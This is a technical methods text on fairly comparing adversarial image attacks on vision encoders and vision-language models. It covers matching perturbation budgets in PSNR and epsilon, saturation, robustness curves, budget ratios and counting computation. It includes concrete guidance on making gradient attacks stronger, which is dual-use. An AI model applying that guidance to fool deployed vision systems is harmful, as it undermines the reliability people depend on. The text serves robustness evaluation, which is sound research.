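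A gap of this size can easily change a result. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, at several levels of distortion. Accuracy on questions with numerical answers was 72.5% on clean images, 50.6% at 45 dB, 38.7% at 40 dB and 25.6% at 35 dB. Each 5 dB drop lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points, more than many of the differences papers report between attacks.

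Belousov and colleagues instead fix epsilon at 3/255 and report that the resulting images have a PSNR of roughly 40 dB. Each of their 50 steps is 4ε/50, or 0.24 of a level, so a pixel value can move from the clean image to the edge of the allowed range in 13 steps and from one edge to the other in 25. *Beyond Classification*, an earlier paper by the same group (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), uses the same settings. A PSNR of 40 dB means that the root-mean-square change is 85% of epsilon, which is plausible for this kind of attack. Any attack at 3/255 has a PSNR of at least 38.6 dB, so none can exceed the 40 dB budget by more than 1.4 dB. An attack can still use less than the budget, but both papers give a single approximate PSNR for three attack algorithms and several tasks, so readers can't tell whether any did.

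A PSNR of 40 dB also permits different perturbations under different values of epsilon. With epsilon at 8/255, the attacker can reach 40 dB by changing a tenth of the values by 8 levels, perhaps all of them on the main object. With epsilon at 3/255, the attacker has to spread the same total squared error over most of the image. The attackers in two papers that both report 40 dB may therefore have had different options.

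### Image size and the fixed L2 budget

Epsilon and PSNR don't depend on the number of pixels, but the L2 norm grows with the square root of N for the same average change per value. The table shows this effect for common image sizes.

| Image size | Colour values | L2 norm at 40 dB | PSNR at an L2 norm of 3.9, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.55 | 23.1 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.9 | 40.0 |
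| 512 × 512 | 786,432 | 8.9 | 47.2 |
| 1024 × 2048 | 6,291,456 | 25.1 | 56.2 |

The last row is the size of a Cityscapes street scene. If an evaluator attacks a classifier at 224 × 224 and a segmenter at 1024 × 2048 with the same L2 budget of 3.9, the segmentation attack gets a root-mean-square change of 0.39 of a level. Rounding to whole levels would erase that change if it were spread evenly. With whole-level changes, the attacker could alter at most about 16% of the values, by one level each. The segmenter would look far more robust than the classifier for reasons unrelated to the task. Budgets that apply to several image sizes should therefore be set in PSNR or epsilon.

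The simplest solution is to run every task at one image size. *Beyond Classification* does this because its diffusion model needs a fixed input size. It resizes the shorter side of each image to 224 pixels and takes the central 224 × 224 crop. This makes the budgets comparable but also changes the task, because a 500 × 375 photograph loses a quarter of its width and any objects in the cropped area.

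### Where in the pipeline to measure

Resizing can make two equal perturbations unequal. Take a 448 × 448 photograph that the system shrinks to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If the perturbation is constant within each block, it passes through unchanged. If neighbouring pixels have independent random signs, the averaging halves the root-mean-square change, which raises the PSNR by 6 dB. Both perturbations had the same PSNR in the original file. An attacker who computes gradients through the resizing step will tend to find perturbations that survive it, and one who ignores that step won't. (Averaging can't increase the L-infinity norm, but bicubic interpolation can, because some of its weights are negative.)

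Distortion is most naturally measured on the image as the attacker submits it. If the attacker uploads a file, that is the file at its original size, and gradients pass through the resizing and cropping. Many benchmarks let the attacker alter the 224 × 224 crop directly, so the crop is the right place to measure, but the results are then weaker evidence about attacks on uploaded files. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't withstand transformations such as resizing and flipping.

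Measuring the perturbation after normalisation is a mistake. Before an image enters the encoder, the software usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. If an evaluator applies a limit of 8/255 to the normalised values, the attacker can change the original pixels by only about 1.8/255.

Segmentation systems often process large images in overlapping windows and merge the results. An attacker who optimises each window separately gets conflicting changes where windows overlap, so it is better to optimise the full image and add up the gradients from all the windows. The evaluator should then measure distortion over the full image, but a PSNR limit alone lets the attacker concentrate the distortion in one area. For example, eight windows of 512 × 512 pixels cover a 1024 × 2048 image without overlap. With a limit of 40 dB for the whole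 image, an attacker could change only one window and lower its PSNR to 31 dB. Adding an epsilon limit restricts this. Including padding in the average also inflates the PSNR. If the software pads the same image to 2048 × 2048, half the pixels are blank and the PSNR rises by 3 dB.

### Rounding and file formats

An 8-bit image stores pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding can change the size of a perturbation. If an attack changes a value from 100 to 100.25, rounding returns it to 100, while a change from 100 to 102.6 is rounded up to 103. Rounding can't push a change past the limit, epsilon, when epsilon is a whole number of levels, but it can when epsilon is 2.5 levels.

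At 40 dB, rounding adds about 1/12 of a squared level to a mean squared error of 6.5 squared levels, which lowers the PSNR by less than 0.1 dB. Rounding accounts for a larger share of the error at smaller budgets, and it can erase a perturbation made up mostly of changes below half a level. Clipping to the valid range reduces the distortion instead. White pixels cannot get brighter, so an image with a lot of white sky may use less of its budget.

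The evaluator should save the attacked image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it, then measure the distortion and run the model on the reloaded image. Pulfer and colleagues save and reload their images this way. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression removes much of the perturbation. When Belousov and colleagues applied JPEG compression to images attacked with PGD, classification accuracy rose from 0% to 52.7%.

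### A limit on each image or on the average

PSNR is logarithmic, so averaging it across images gives too little weight to the most distorted ones. If an attack produces one image at 34 dB and another at 46 dB, the average PSNR is 40 dB. But their mean squared errors are 0.000398 and 0.000025, and the average of these corresponds to 36.7 dB. The average PSNR is never below the PSNR of the average error, and the gap widens as the distortion becomes more uneven. An attack that distorts all images equally and one that doesn't can therefore both average 40 dB, even though the second has more than twice the mean squared error.

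Averaging the squared errors fixes the arithmetic but still lets the attacker move budget between images. Suppose an attack needs a root-mean-square change of 1 level to succeed on half the images in a test set and 3 levels on the other half. With a limit of 40 dB on each image, which is 2.55 levels, the attack succeeds on only the first half. With a limit of 40 dB on the average squared error, the attacker can use a squared error of 1 on each easy image and 9 on each hard one. The average is then 5, which is within the limit of 6.5, so the attack succeeds on every image.

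A hard limit on each image's distortion is better for comparing attacks because both attackers then have the same permitted set for every image. The ordering result holds image by image only if they do. A limit on the average distortion suits an attacker who submits a whole collection and cares only about its overall quality, which is a less common threat.

### Auditing a published budget

Pulfer and colleagues' budget is a good case for practice because they describe it in more detail than most papers do. They state an epsilon of 8/255, 50 steps with a step size of 0.0004, and a target PSNR of 40 dB. The published workshop paper and the preprint give the same values. However, epsilon, the step size and the number of steps don't fix the PSNR at 40 dB, and neither the paper nor the supplement describes a procedure for enforcing that target.

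Epsilon doesn't enforce the 40 dB, because a limit of 8/255 guarantees only 30.1 dB. If each step moves a value by 0.0004 in the direction of the gradient's sign, it moves 0.102 of a level, and 50 steps move it by at most 5.1 levels. The attack never reaches the limit of 8 levels, so epsilon has no effect, and these settings guarantee 34.0 dB. A result of 40 dB requires a root-mean-square change of half the 5.1-level maximum, which could happen if many values reverse direction along the way. So 40 dB may just be the average result of these settings.

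That can't explain all of their results, though. The PaliGemma tests use three different targets, and the iBOT test uses 32 dB, where the root-mean-square change is 6.4 levels. Fifty sign steps of the stated size can't produce a change that large. Some setting must have changed with the target, and the text doesn't identify it.

Other readings of the algorithm fit even less well. If the steps used the raw gradient, as printed, the gradient's average length would have to be at least 194 to cover the L2 distance of 3.9 that corresponds to 40 dB at 224 × 224. Following a slope that steep over that distance would lower the loss by more than 700, but the loss is a cosine and can fall by at most 2. The code must therefore use the sign of the gradient or rescale it, unless the steps overshoot wildly. The steps also cannot be sign steps on the normalised image, because 50 of them would change the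 pixels by at most 1.15 levels and leave the PSNR at 46.9 dB or higher.

The PSNR formula also mistakenly divides 255² by a mean squared error computed on colour values between 0 and 1. As written, it adds 48.1 dB to every result. Even replacing a black image with a white one would score 48.1 dB, so no attack could lower the PSNR to 40 dB. The experiments presumably used an error computed on the 0 to 255 scale.

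The paper therefore doesn't make clear whether 40 dB was a limit on each image or an average, or whether the task-specific attacks met it in the same way as the task-agnostic ones. The code is public, and anyone building on the figures should check how it sets the distortion. A decibel or two is unlikely to account for the large effects, such as the patch-token attack's lead over the segmentation attack on classification, but it could affect the relative efficiency of 102%, which is based on a difference of 1.4 points of mIoU.

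### A procedure for equalising two attacks

The following procedure gives both attacks the same permitted set and then checks how much of it each one used.

1. Choose the point in the pipeline where the attacker hands over the image, and fix the image size there. Measure every distance at this point, before normalisation and without padding.
2. Set two limits for each image, an epsilon and a minimum PSNR (the next section discusses how large they should be). An epsilon of 8/255 with a minimum of 40 dB is one workable pair. Convert the PSNR P into a maximum root-mean-square change, r = 10^(−P/20), which is 0.01 for 40 dB.
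3. After each gradient step of either attack, clip every change to between −ε and ε, then clip the image to the valid range. If the root-mean-square change s is still greater than r, multiply the whole perturbation by r/s. This moves every value back towards the clean image, so it can't break the limits already applied.
4. Round the final image to whole levels, save it as a PNG file and reload it. If rounding has taken it over the PSNR limit, shrink the unrounded perturbation by 1% and round again, repeating this until the image complies.
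5. Measure the L-infinity norm, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS of every reloaded image. Publish the median and the spread for each attack, along with the difference in PSNR between the two attacks on the same image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* sets a good example by reporting the largest change its attack actually made, which was exactly 8/255 in every test condition.
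6. If one attack regularly uses less of the budget than the other, rerun it with larger or more steps. Simply stretching its finished perturbation isn't a fair substitute, because the attack might have found a different perturbation with the extra room.
7. If a gap remains, run a second comparison in which the other attack gets, for each image, only as much distortion as the weaker spender used. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* does something similar for the L1 norm, optimising the two perturbations independently and reporting the relative error of the match. Its paired analysis includes only the images on which both attacks succeeded. That suits a study of the perturbation's shape, but a comparison of damage has to include the failures as well.

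## Choosing the size of the perturbation

Two attacks with the same permitted set of perturbations can still be impossible to rank if the set is too large. Accuracy and mIoU can't fall below zero, so once both attacks have driven a metric to zero, the stronger one can't lower it further. This is called saturation. The budget can also be so small that neither attack does much damage, and the difference between them may then be no larger than the measurement noise.

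### Saturation at 8/255

Kowalczuk and colleagues give examples of both saturated and unsaturated comparisons. They tested the small and base DINOv2 and a base-sized DINO, with a linear head for each task, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. They also tested a copy of the DINO encoder that they had fine-tuned with DeACL, a defence that needs no labels. DeACL trains the copy to match the original encoder's features on clean images and to keep the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean one.

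The table shows one dataset for each task: CIFAR-10 for classification, Pascal VOC for segmentation and NYU-Depth v2 for depth estimation. The depth metric is the root-mean-square error, so higher values mean more damage.

| Encoder | Metric | Clean | Feature attack | Task-specific attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small | Accuracy, % | 94 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| DINOv2 small | mIoU, % | 83 | 0 | 1 | 101% |
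| DINOv2 small | Depth error | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |
| DINOv2 base | Accuracy, % | 98 | 4 | 0 | 96% |
| DINOv2 base | mIoU, % | 83 | 0 | 1 | 101% |
| DINOv2 base | Depth error | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 36% |
| DINO | Accuracy, % | 94 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| DINO | mIoU, % | 56 | 6 | 0 | 89% |
| DINO | Depth error | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |
| DINO with DeACL | Accuracy, % | 91 | 73 | 2 | 20% |
| DINO with DeACL | mIoU, % | 51 | 30 | 2 | 43% |
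| DINO with DeACL | Depth error | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 23% |

On the standard encoders, the two attacks look almost equally strong in classification and segmentation. For DINO on CIFAR-10, the feature attack lowers accuracy by 93 points and the task-specific attack by 94, a relative efficiency of 99%. On the DeACL copy, the drops are 18 and 89 points, a relative efficiency of 20%. The gap on the DeACL copy is similar for the other datasets, with relative efficiencies between 15% (segmentation of Cityscapes) and 43% (segmentation of ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes). Not every result on a standard encoder is saturated, since the base DINOv2 kept 20% accuracy on STL-10, another classification dataset, under the feature attack and 0% under the task-specific one.

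Depth error does not saturate at zero under attack, and it differs between the two attacks even on the standard encoders. For the small DINOv2, the feature attack raises the error by 1.05 and the task-specific attack raises it by 2.11. With the same encoder, budget and number of steps, the relative efficiency is therefore 50% on depth and about 100% on the other two tasks. Saturation may not explain all of this difference, because the depth head receives the class token along with each patch token, but the feature attack for this task targets only the patch tokens.

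The gap on the DeACL copy also has more than one possible cause. DeACL trains the encoder on images that move its features as far as possible, which is what the feature attack is designed to do, so the 20% partly measures how well the defence blocks that attack. A smaller budget on the standard encoder would be a cleaner test of how much an attacker gains by knowing the head.

Even the task-specific results on the DeACL copy may be saturated. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained it with a budget of 4/255 but tested it at 8/255. They attribute its failure against task-specific attacks to a mismatch between the training and test images. As evidence, they note that it kept 23% accuracy on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. The doubled budget could also have contributed, and a test at 4/255 would help separate the two explanations.

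### What equality at one budget shows

For every image and attack, there is a smallest budget at which the attack changes the prediction. Accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images for which this smallest budget is greater than ε. Two attacks can therefore both reduce accuracy to 0% at 8/255 even if one needs only 1/255 and the other needs 7/255.

This is still useful to a developer who expects attackers to have a budget of 8/255, because it means keeping the head secret won't protect the system. But it doesn't show that knowing the head is useless to the attacker. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe the feature attack as on par with the task-specific one in segmentation. The two do similar damage at 8/255, but they may not be equally strong.

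Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 96%, and both attacks lower it linearly as the budget grows. The task-specific attack reduces it to zero at 1/255, and the task-agnostic attack does so at 4/255. The relative efficiency of the task-agnostic attack is then 25% at any budget up to 1/255, 50% at 2/255 and 100% from 4/255 upwards. Two evaluators could both measure correctly and still disagree on whether the task-agnostic attack is a quarter as effective or just as effective, because they chose different budgets.

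Saturation can also make comparisons of encoders misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that segmentation performance fell by 74–84% under attack regardless of how the encoder had been trained. It suggests that the drops were similar because the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module, not the encoder. But a budget that nearly overwhelms every encoder would produce the same pattern. Results at several smaller budgets would show which explanation is right.

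### Robustness curves

The most direct remedy is to measure performance at many budgets and plot a robustness curve. Göpfert (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to replace measurements at a single budget, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used them to compare defences and attacks.

The practice of reporting more than one budget spread slowly. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences gave results for only one budget. Their tests on CIFAR-10 show that the ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. Among four classifiers trained for robustness, the one with standard adversarial training had the lowest error at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026),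 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing epsilon moved each of the ten ImageNet models they ranked by at least two places.

These studies compare models. For two attacks on the same system, theory limits the shape of the curves. An ideal attack's curve never rises as the budget grows, because every image allowed by a smaller budget is also allowed by a larger one. An ideal task-specific attack's curve never lies above the task-agnostic curve on the same metric, because the ordering result from the earlier comparison holds at every budget. Measured curves can break these rules for the same reasons that relative efficiency can exceed 100%. The evaluator can fix a rising curve by keeping the image from the smaller budget as a candidate at the larger one. Two task-agnostic attacks, such as one on the class token and one on the patch tokens, have no fixed order, so their curves can cross.

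Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing budgets in advance by using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's prediction. If d(x) is the size of the perturbation found for image x, the accuracy at every budget follows from a single run:

accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

(Images that the system already gets wrong have d(x) = 0.) This works well for classification, where an attack on an image either succeeds or fails. In segmentation, the evaluator has to define success first, for example as halving the share of correctly labelled pixels.

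A feature attack has no success criterion of its own, but the evaluator can use the binary search from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. If an attack succeeds at 8/255, the evaluator tries 4/255. If that fails, the evaluator tries 6/255, and so on until the interval is narrow enough. The evaluator uses the head only to score the finished images, so the attack remains task-agnostic.

### The area under a curve

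The area under a robustness curve summarises it in one number. Scionis and colleagues define the area for an attack a as

A(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_min

where ρₐ(ε) is the accuracy under the attack at budget ε, and ε_min is the smallest budget at which all the attacks in their pool together bring accuracy to zero. A stronger attack has a smaller area. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it isn't comparable between models that start at different levels. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, therefore normalises the area by clean performance.

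The upper limit of the integral matters most when the evaluator turns areas into a relative efficiency. The natural measure is the area between the clean level and the task-agnostic curve, divided by the area between the clean level and the task-specific curve. In the straight-line example, this ratio is 25% with an upper limit of 1/255, 57% with 4/255, 80% with 8/255 and 90% with 16/255. Above 4/255 both curves are at zero, so extending the range only adds the same amount to both areas. Scionis and colleagues' rule would end the integral at 1/255, where the stronger attack's curve reaches zero, and the ratio would be 25%.

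Under their rule, a single unusually robust image can greatly increase ε_min. Stopping where the reference attack comes within a percentage point or two of the floor would avoid this. The area does not show where on the curve two attacks differ, so it should be reported alongside the curve.

### The ratio of budgets

The evaluator can instead choose a level of damage, such as the loss of half the clean performance, and find the smallest budget at which each attack causes it. Dividing the task-agnostic budget by the task-specific one gives a budget ratio. In the straight-line example, the task-agnostic attack needs 2/255 to halve accuracy and the task-specific attack needs 0.5/255, a ratio of 4. In this example, the ratio is the same at every level of damage, and testing larger budgets doesn't change it.

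Two published segmentation attacks show how to calculate the ratio from an ordinary table of results. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, compared CosPGD, an earlier attack, with SEA, their own set of three attacks. Both are task-specific, so the figures illustrate the method and not the value of knowing the head. On a model trained for robustness, with a clean mIoU of 75.9, CosPGD left an mIoU of 26.4 at 12/255. SEA left 34.6 at 8/255 and 5.5 at 12/255. Linear interpolation gives the budget at which SEA would also have left 26.4:

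8 + 4 × (34.6 − 26.4)/(34.6 − 5.5) ≈ 9.1

The ratio is 12/9.1, or about 1.3, so CosPGD needs about 30% more budget than SEA to do the same damage. The table repeats the calculation for the other budgets and for an undefended model with a clean mIoU of 77.2, taking SEA as the reference attack.

| Model | Epsilon | mIoU under CosPGD | mIoU under SEA | Relative efficiency of CosPGD | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
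| Undefended | 0.25/255 | 48.0 | 36.9 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Undefended | 0.5/255 | 24.0 | 8.6 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Undefended | 1/255 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 90% | 1.9 |
| Robust | 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 94% | 1.1 |
| Robust | 8/255 | 47.3 | 34.6 | 69% | 1.3 |
| Robust | 12/255 | 26.4 | 5.5 | 70% | 1.3 |

On the undefended model, CosPGD's relative efficiency rises from 72% to 90% as the budget grows. This is due to saturation, since SEA has almost no mIoU left to remove. The budget ratio falls over the same range, so CosPGD is not catching up. At 1/255, it does 90% as much damage as SEA, but SEA could have matched it with about half the budget.

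The ratio is not constant, so it is worth reporting at two or three levels of damage. On the robust model at 4/255, the attacks hardly differ by either measure, and a test at that budget alone would have missed SEA's advantage. Interpolating over such wide gaps is also rough. An evaluator who can run more tests should add a budget close to the crossing point. (SEA's three attacks also use three times as many steps as the single CosPGD run, which may account for some of the difference.)

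When the budget is measured in PSNR, the equivalent of the ratio is the difference in decibels between the two attacks at equal damage. A difference of D dB corresponds to a ratio of 10^(D/20) in root-mean-square change, so a ratio of 1.3 is about 2.3 dB.

If an attack doesn't cause the chosen damage even at the largest budget tested, the evaluator can only give a bound on the ratio. For the DeACL copy on CIFAR-10, the task-specific attack more than halves accuracy at 8/255 and the feature attack does not, so the ratio is greater than 1. For the standard encoders, both attacks more than halve accuracy, so results at one budget give no information about the ratio.

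### Different metrics saturate at different budgets

Pulfer and colleagues tested PaliGemma on captioning and question answering. The CIDEr score measures how closely the model's captions match captions written by people. The other three columns give accuracy on questions with numerical answers, yes-or-no questions and all other questions.

| PSNR | Root-mean-square change, levels | CIDEr | Number, % | Yes/no, % | Other, % |
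|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 72.5 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 53.4 |
| 40 dB | 2.6 | 16.4 | 38.7 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 28.5 |

The attack removes 75% of the CIDEr score at 45 dB and 97% at 35 dB. At the same budgets, accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls by 13% and 30% of its clean value. Two attacks compared at 35 dB would therefore be close to saturation in captioning but far from it in question answering. A fair comparison of captioning attacks would need budgets well above 45 dB.

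Yes-or-no questions look unusually robust partly because a model that has lost all useful information about the image can still guess right about half the time. An attacker who knows the task can push accuracy below 50% by aiming for the wrong answer, but a feature attack can't target a wrong answer. If 50% counts as total failure, accuracy on these questions falls halfway from its clean level to failure at about 38 dB, estimated by interpolation. The other two question types lose half their clean accuracy at about 39 dB, so on this measure all three types are about equally vulnerable. For each metric, the evaluator should therefore state both the clean level and the level that counts as total failure.

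The sweep shows why one budget is unlikely to suit several tasks. It doesn't include a task-specific attack, so it can't measure how much an attacker would gain by knowing the rest of the model.

### The case for small budgets

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue for small budgets in a related setting, transfer, where an attacker makes an image using one model and tries it on another. Tests of transfer often use untargeted attacks at 16/255. Wang and colleagues object that a perturbation this large may damage the content of the image, so that many models fail even if they don't share a weakness. Their primary protocol uses untargeted attacks at 4/255.

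In one set of tests, seven attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model. The strongest fooled three other classifiers 71.9% of the time on average with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but only 14.3% of the time at 4/255. Success at 16/255 also depended heavily on the source model. Plain PGD succeeded 6.2% of the time with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% with a robust Swin-B (a type of vision transformer), although the second average covers four target models.

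These results show that the budget and the source model matter a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that distortion alone causes the failures. Any attack should be less effective with a quarter of the budget. If a change of 16/255 alone were enough to ruin an image, plain PGD from the ResNet-50 would have succeeded far more often than 6.2% of the time. Random noise of the same size is a more direct control, because if the noise does little damage and the attack does a lot, the damage comes from the perturbation's direction rather than its size.

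The same concern applies to task-agnostic attacks, because a feature attack with a large budget might remove detail that every head needs, and the resulting failures could be mistaken for a weakness common to all tasks. Pulfer and colleagues' results suggest that DINOv2 tolerates a good deal of generic distortion. Under heavy blur, the small version still reached 94.5% accuracy and 80.3% mIoU on Pascal VOC, close to its clean scores of 96.3% and 81.4%.

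A budget of 4/255 suits transfer tests but is often still too large when the attacker has full access to an undefended model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD images made on a ResNet-50 fooled that same model 100% of the time at both 16/255 and 4/255. Croce and colleagues' undefended segmentation model already scored close to zero at 1/255.

A rounded image can't contain changes smaller than 1/255, so the budgets of 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 in Croce and colleagues' tests apply only to unrounded images. To test files that an attacker could submit, an evaluator can keep epsilon at 1/255 and lower the budget by requiring a higher PSNR. Changing every value by one level gives 48.1 dB, changing half of them gives 51.1 dB and changing a quarter gives 54.2 dB. Shrinking the whole perturbation to meet these budgets and then rounding it would erase most of it, so it is better to keep the one-level changes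 where the gradient is largest and reset the other values.

### The case for large budgets

Tests of robust models need larger budgets because small perturbations have little effect on these models. Wang and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, and PGD with full access succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images. The average success rate fell to 5.8% when they transferred the adversarial images from one classifier to another. With rates this low, an evaluator needs many images to detect a difference between two attacks. Croce and colleagues use larger budgets for robust models, testing them at 4/255 to 12/255 and undefended models at 0.25/255 to 1/255.

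Pulfer and colleagues found limited transfer between encoders at 40 dB, so they also tested a larger perturbation, at 32 dB. DINOv2 still kept 85.5% accuracy on task-agnostic PGD images made with iBOT and 83.1% on task-specific ones. With SIA, an attack designed to transfer, these figures fell to 39.2% and 42.1%. The SIA results are a more sensitive comparison than the PGD results because they are far from both clean accuracy and zero. The task-agnostic attack was the weaker of the two with PGD but the stronger with SIA, so a conclusion drawn from PGD alone might not hold for stronger transfer methods.

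A very large budget is useful for checking that an attack works, even when it is not useful for ranking attacks. Croce and colleagues note that their attacks eventually reduce accuracy to zero as epsilon grows, which they take as evidence that the gradients contain valid information. If performance stays high at a budget large enough to drastically change much of the image, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

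### Choosing a range

No fixed set of budgets suits every encoder. Risse and colleagues make the same point about datasets, since what counts as a small change depends on how far apart the classes are. A short pilot test can find the informative range:

1. Set aside about 100 images that won't appear in the final test. Run the strengthened reference attack and the task-agnostic attack on them at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, for every task.
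2. Start the range where the reference attack removes about a tenth of the clean performance on the most sensitive task. If it removes much more than that at 1/255, add PSNR limits of 51 and 54 dB, and higher ones if necessary.
3. End the range where the task-agnostic attack comes close to the floor on the least sensitive task. Then add or subtract epsilon at random from every pixel value and measure the damage. If this noise alone removes more than a few per cent of the clean performance, use that budget only as a check on the attacks.
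4. Choose five to seven budgets in this range, each between 1.4 and 2 times the one before. Equal ratios put more measurements at the small budgets, where undefended systems lose most of their performance. Include 4/255 and 8/255 if they fall in the range, so that readers can compare the results with published ones.
5. If the encoder has been trained to resist attacks, include its training budget and at least one budget on either side. Risse and colleagues found that some robust models' curves change slope near the training budget, possibly because the training had overfitted to it. For the DeACL copy, 2, 4 and 8/255 would be the minimum.
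6. Write the list down before the full test and use it for every task. Some tasks will saturate before others, but a common list shows where each one does and prevents the evaluator from choosing the most flattering budget afterwards.
7. Run both attacks afresh at each budget, with a step size that shrinks or grows with epsilon. Plot both curves, and report the budget ratio at the points where a quarter, half and three quarters of the performance above the floor is gone.

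## Matching computation, tuning and information

Two attacks can obey the same distortion limits and one can still have an advantage because it ran for longer, had better settings or had access to the correct labels. To measure how much access to the task head helps an attack, an evaluator has to equalise these factors too, or at least report them.

### Counting passes in AttackBench

The number of steps is a poor measure of computation. A step of PGD runs the network forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient, but other attacks restart several times or search for good settings as they go. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every forward and backward pass. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and allowed each 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of plain PGD.

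A wrapper around the classifier counts each attack's passes and enforces the limit without changes to the attack's code. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best image found at any point, because many implementations return the last image even when an earlier one was better.

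"Best" means the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD, don't minimize the perturbation, so AttackBench runs them at ten budgets, chosen by a binary search like the one described earlier. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves PGD about 100 steps at each budget.

### Local optimality

AttackBench scores each attack against an "empirical best attack", which takes for every image the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. The score, called local optimality, is

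ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two robustness curves from zero to ε₀. (The printed formula has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ, but that would be zero by definition, and the accompanying text makes clear that the clean accuracy is meant.) The formula gives the ratio of areas from the discussion of robustness curves, with an ensemble as the reference attack.

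Suppose a classifier gets four clean images right, and two attacks need the following perturbations, in levels, to fool it:

| Image | Task-specific | Task-agnostic | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The best attack needs 4 levels for the hardest image, so ε₀ is 4. When clean accuracy is 100%, the area under a curve is the average perturbation, with any value above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The areas are 2.25 for the task-specific attack, 3 for the task-agnostic attack and 2 for the best attack. The task-specific attack scores (4 − 2.25)/(4 − 2), or 87.5%, and the task-agnostic attack scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 50%.

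If the task-specific attack alone were the reference, the task-agnostic attack would score 1/1.75, or 57%. Using the ensemble as the reference lowers that score because the ensemble corrects the task-specific attack's poor result on image 3. The strengthened reference described earlier, which keeps the task-agnostic image as a candidate, makes the same correction.

As with the earlier area measure, a single robust image can distort the score. If a fifth image needed 40 levels under both attacks, the task-agnostic attack's score would rise from 50% to 96% and the task-specific attack's to 99%, although neither attack had improved. Scores can also fall over time because a new attack that finds smaller perturbations changes the reference for all the others.

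### Differences between implementations

Cinà and colleagues average local optimality over five models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. No attack reached 100%. Under the L-infinity norm, the highest scores were 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, both for a version of APGD that tries several target classes. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

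The same attack can score very differently in two software libraries:

| Norm and dataset | Stronger APGD implementation | Weaker APGD implementation |
|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | Art, 25.6% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 97.5% | Art, 77.5% |
| L2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

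Art's version starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so Art's version runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap between the original code and AdvLib on ImageNet to the loss. The original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to a loss based on differences between the head's raw outputs. The loss may not fully explain this gap, because the two implementations performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

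AttackBench runs every implementation with its default settings. This treats the attacks alike, but a library's choice of defaults can then determine an attack's rank. AttackBench covers only attacks on classifiers, so it doesn't rank feature attacks. Its results still give an evaluator good reason to run the task-specific and task-agnostic attacks through the same code, with the same solver, starting point and projection, and to change only the loss. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake a difference between two libraries for the benefit of knowing the head.

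### Counting passes when only one attack uses a head

The evaluator can attach one counter to the encoder and another to each head. The table gives the counts for 100 steps of PGD. The extra forward pass records the features or the system's answers on the clean image. An attack that uses true labels doesn't need it.

| Attack | Encoder forward | Encoder backward | Head forward | Head backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
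| Task-agnostic | 101 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Task-specific, one head | 101 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Joint, three heads | 101 | 100 | 303 | 300 |
| Three separate task-specific attacks | 301 | 300 | 303 | 300 |

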